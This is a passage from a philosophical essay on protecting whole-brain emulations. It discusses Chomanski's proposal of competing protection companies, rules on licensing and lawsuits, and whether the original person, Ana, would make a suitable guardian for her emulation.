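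Chomanski rejects both having no rules and a total ban, which would lose any benefits of emulation and might create a black market. The alternatives are to license makers, monitor them and punish abuse, but imperfect people would run all three. Interest groups might capture a licensing agency. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and sees little solid evidence that research review boards protect participants. Sandberg's protections have a similar weakness, because somebody would have to enforce the emulation's ownership of its hardware. Voters could contest bad policies, but they might not care enough about emulations to look into those policies.

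Chomanski's preferred solution is competition. Emulations that earned money could pay rival companies to protect them and switch if they were unhappy. They might also choose their citizenship, so that countries would compete for their taxes. Their protectors would then have a selfish reason to do the job well. The proposal is only a sketch, and it suits an established emulation better than one that has just woken. On its first day, Ana's emulation has no income or savings, and the clinic may control every message it sends.

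Chomanski notes that if emulation preserved personal identity, clients could hire a protection company before the scan. Ana could do the same for an emulation who would be someone new, as expectant parents arrange health insurance before a birth. The contract could require the company to speak to the emulation in private on the first day and to take it elsewhere if it asked. Because emulated animals cannot complain for themselves, Chomanski also suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule might help a human emulation whose maker had cut it off from the outside world, although it would give people who wanted to sue a reason to hope for abuse.

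### Whether Ana would make a good guardian

Someone outside the computer may also have to look after the emulation's interests. Pruss observes that parents are normally the first people anyone turns to for a child, and Ana seems an obvious candidate in the same way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rights and duties between parent and child as aimed at the child's welfare and justified by it. If that standard applies here, being the original is not enough to qualify Ana.

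Ana would be better placed than anyone else to notice if the clinic quietly edited her emulation to make it more obedient. The emulation itself might not notice, because its new preferences would feel like its own. But if Ana has always hated working at weekends and her emulation now volunteers for Sundays, she can ask the clinic why. Her evidence would be especially useful if someone had damaged or paused the emulation and it could not speak for itself.

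But Ana's knowledge goes out of date. After five years in software, the emulation may want things she has never wanted, and she could easily mistake a real change of mind for tampering. She may also find it harder than a stranger would to accept that the emulation disagrees with her.

Ana's interests can also conflict with the emulation's. It knows things about her that she would prefer to keep private, and it may want a share of her savings or hope to see her husband. A guardian who stood to gain from the emulation's silence would be a poor judge of how often it should be allowed to call other people.

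Sympathy might not solve this. Chomanski expects makers to lack the special bond that restrains most parents from abusing their power. Ana may well feel such a bond but express it by treating the emulation as she treats herself. Many people who would never ask a colleague to work through an illness do it themselves. If Ana regards the emulation as another Ana, she may volunteer it for a risky experiment as she would volunteer herself, and feel generous for doing so.

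The emulation can make most decisions for itself, but it needs people outside who can sign a lease for a new computer, call a lawyer or notice that it has stopped answering messages. Once awake, it can appoint these people itself and later dismiss them. On Chomanski's definition, Ana would make the emulation less vulnerable if she could supply a computer independently of the clinic. But if she became its only guardian and held the only key, it would be as vulnerable to her as it had been to the clinic.
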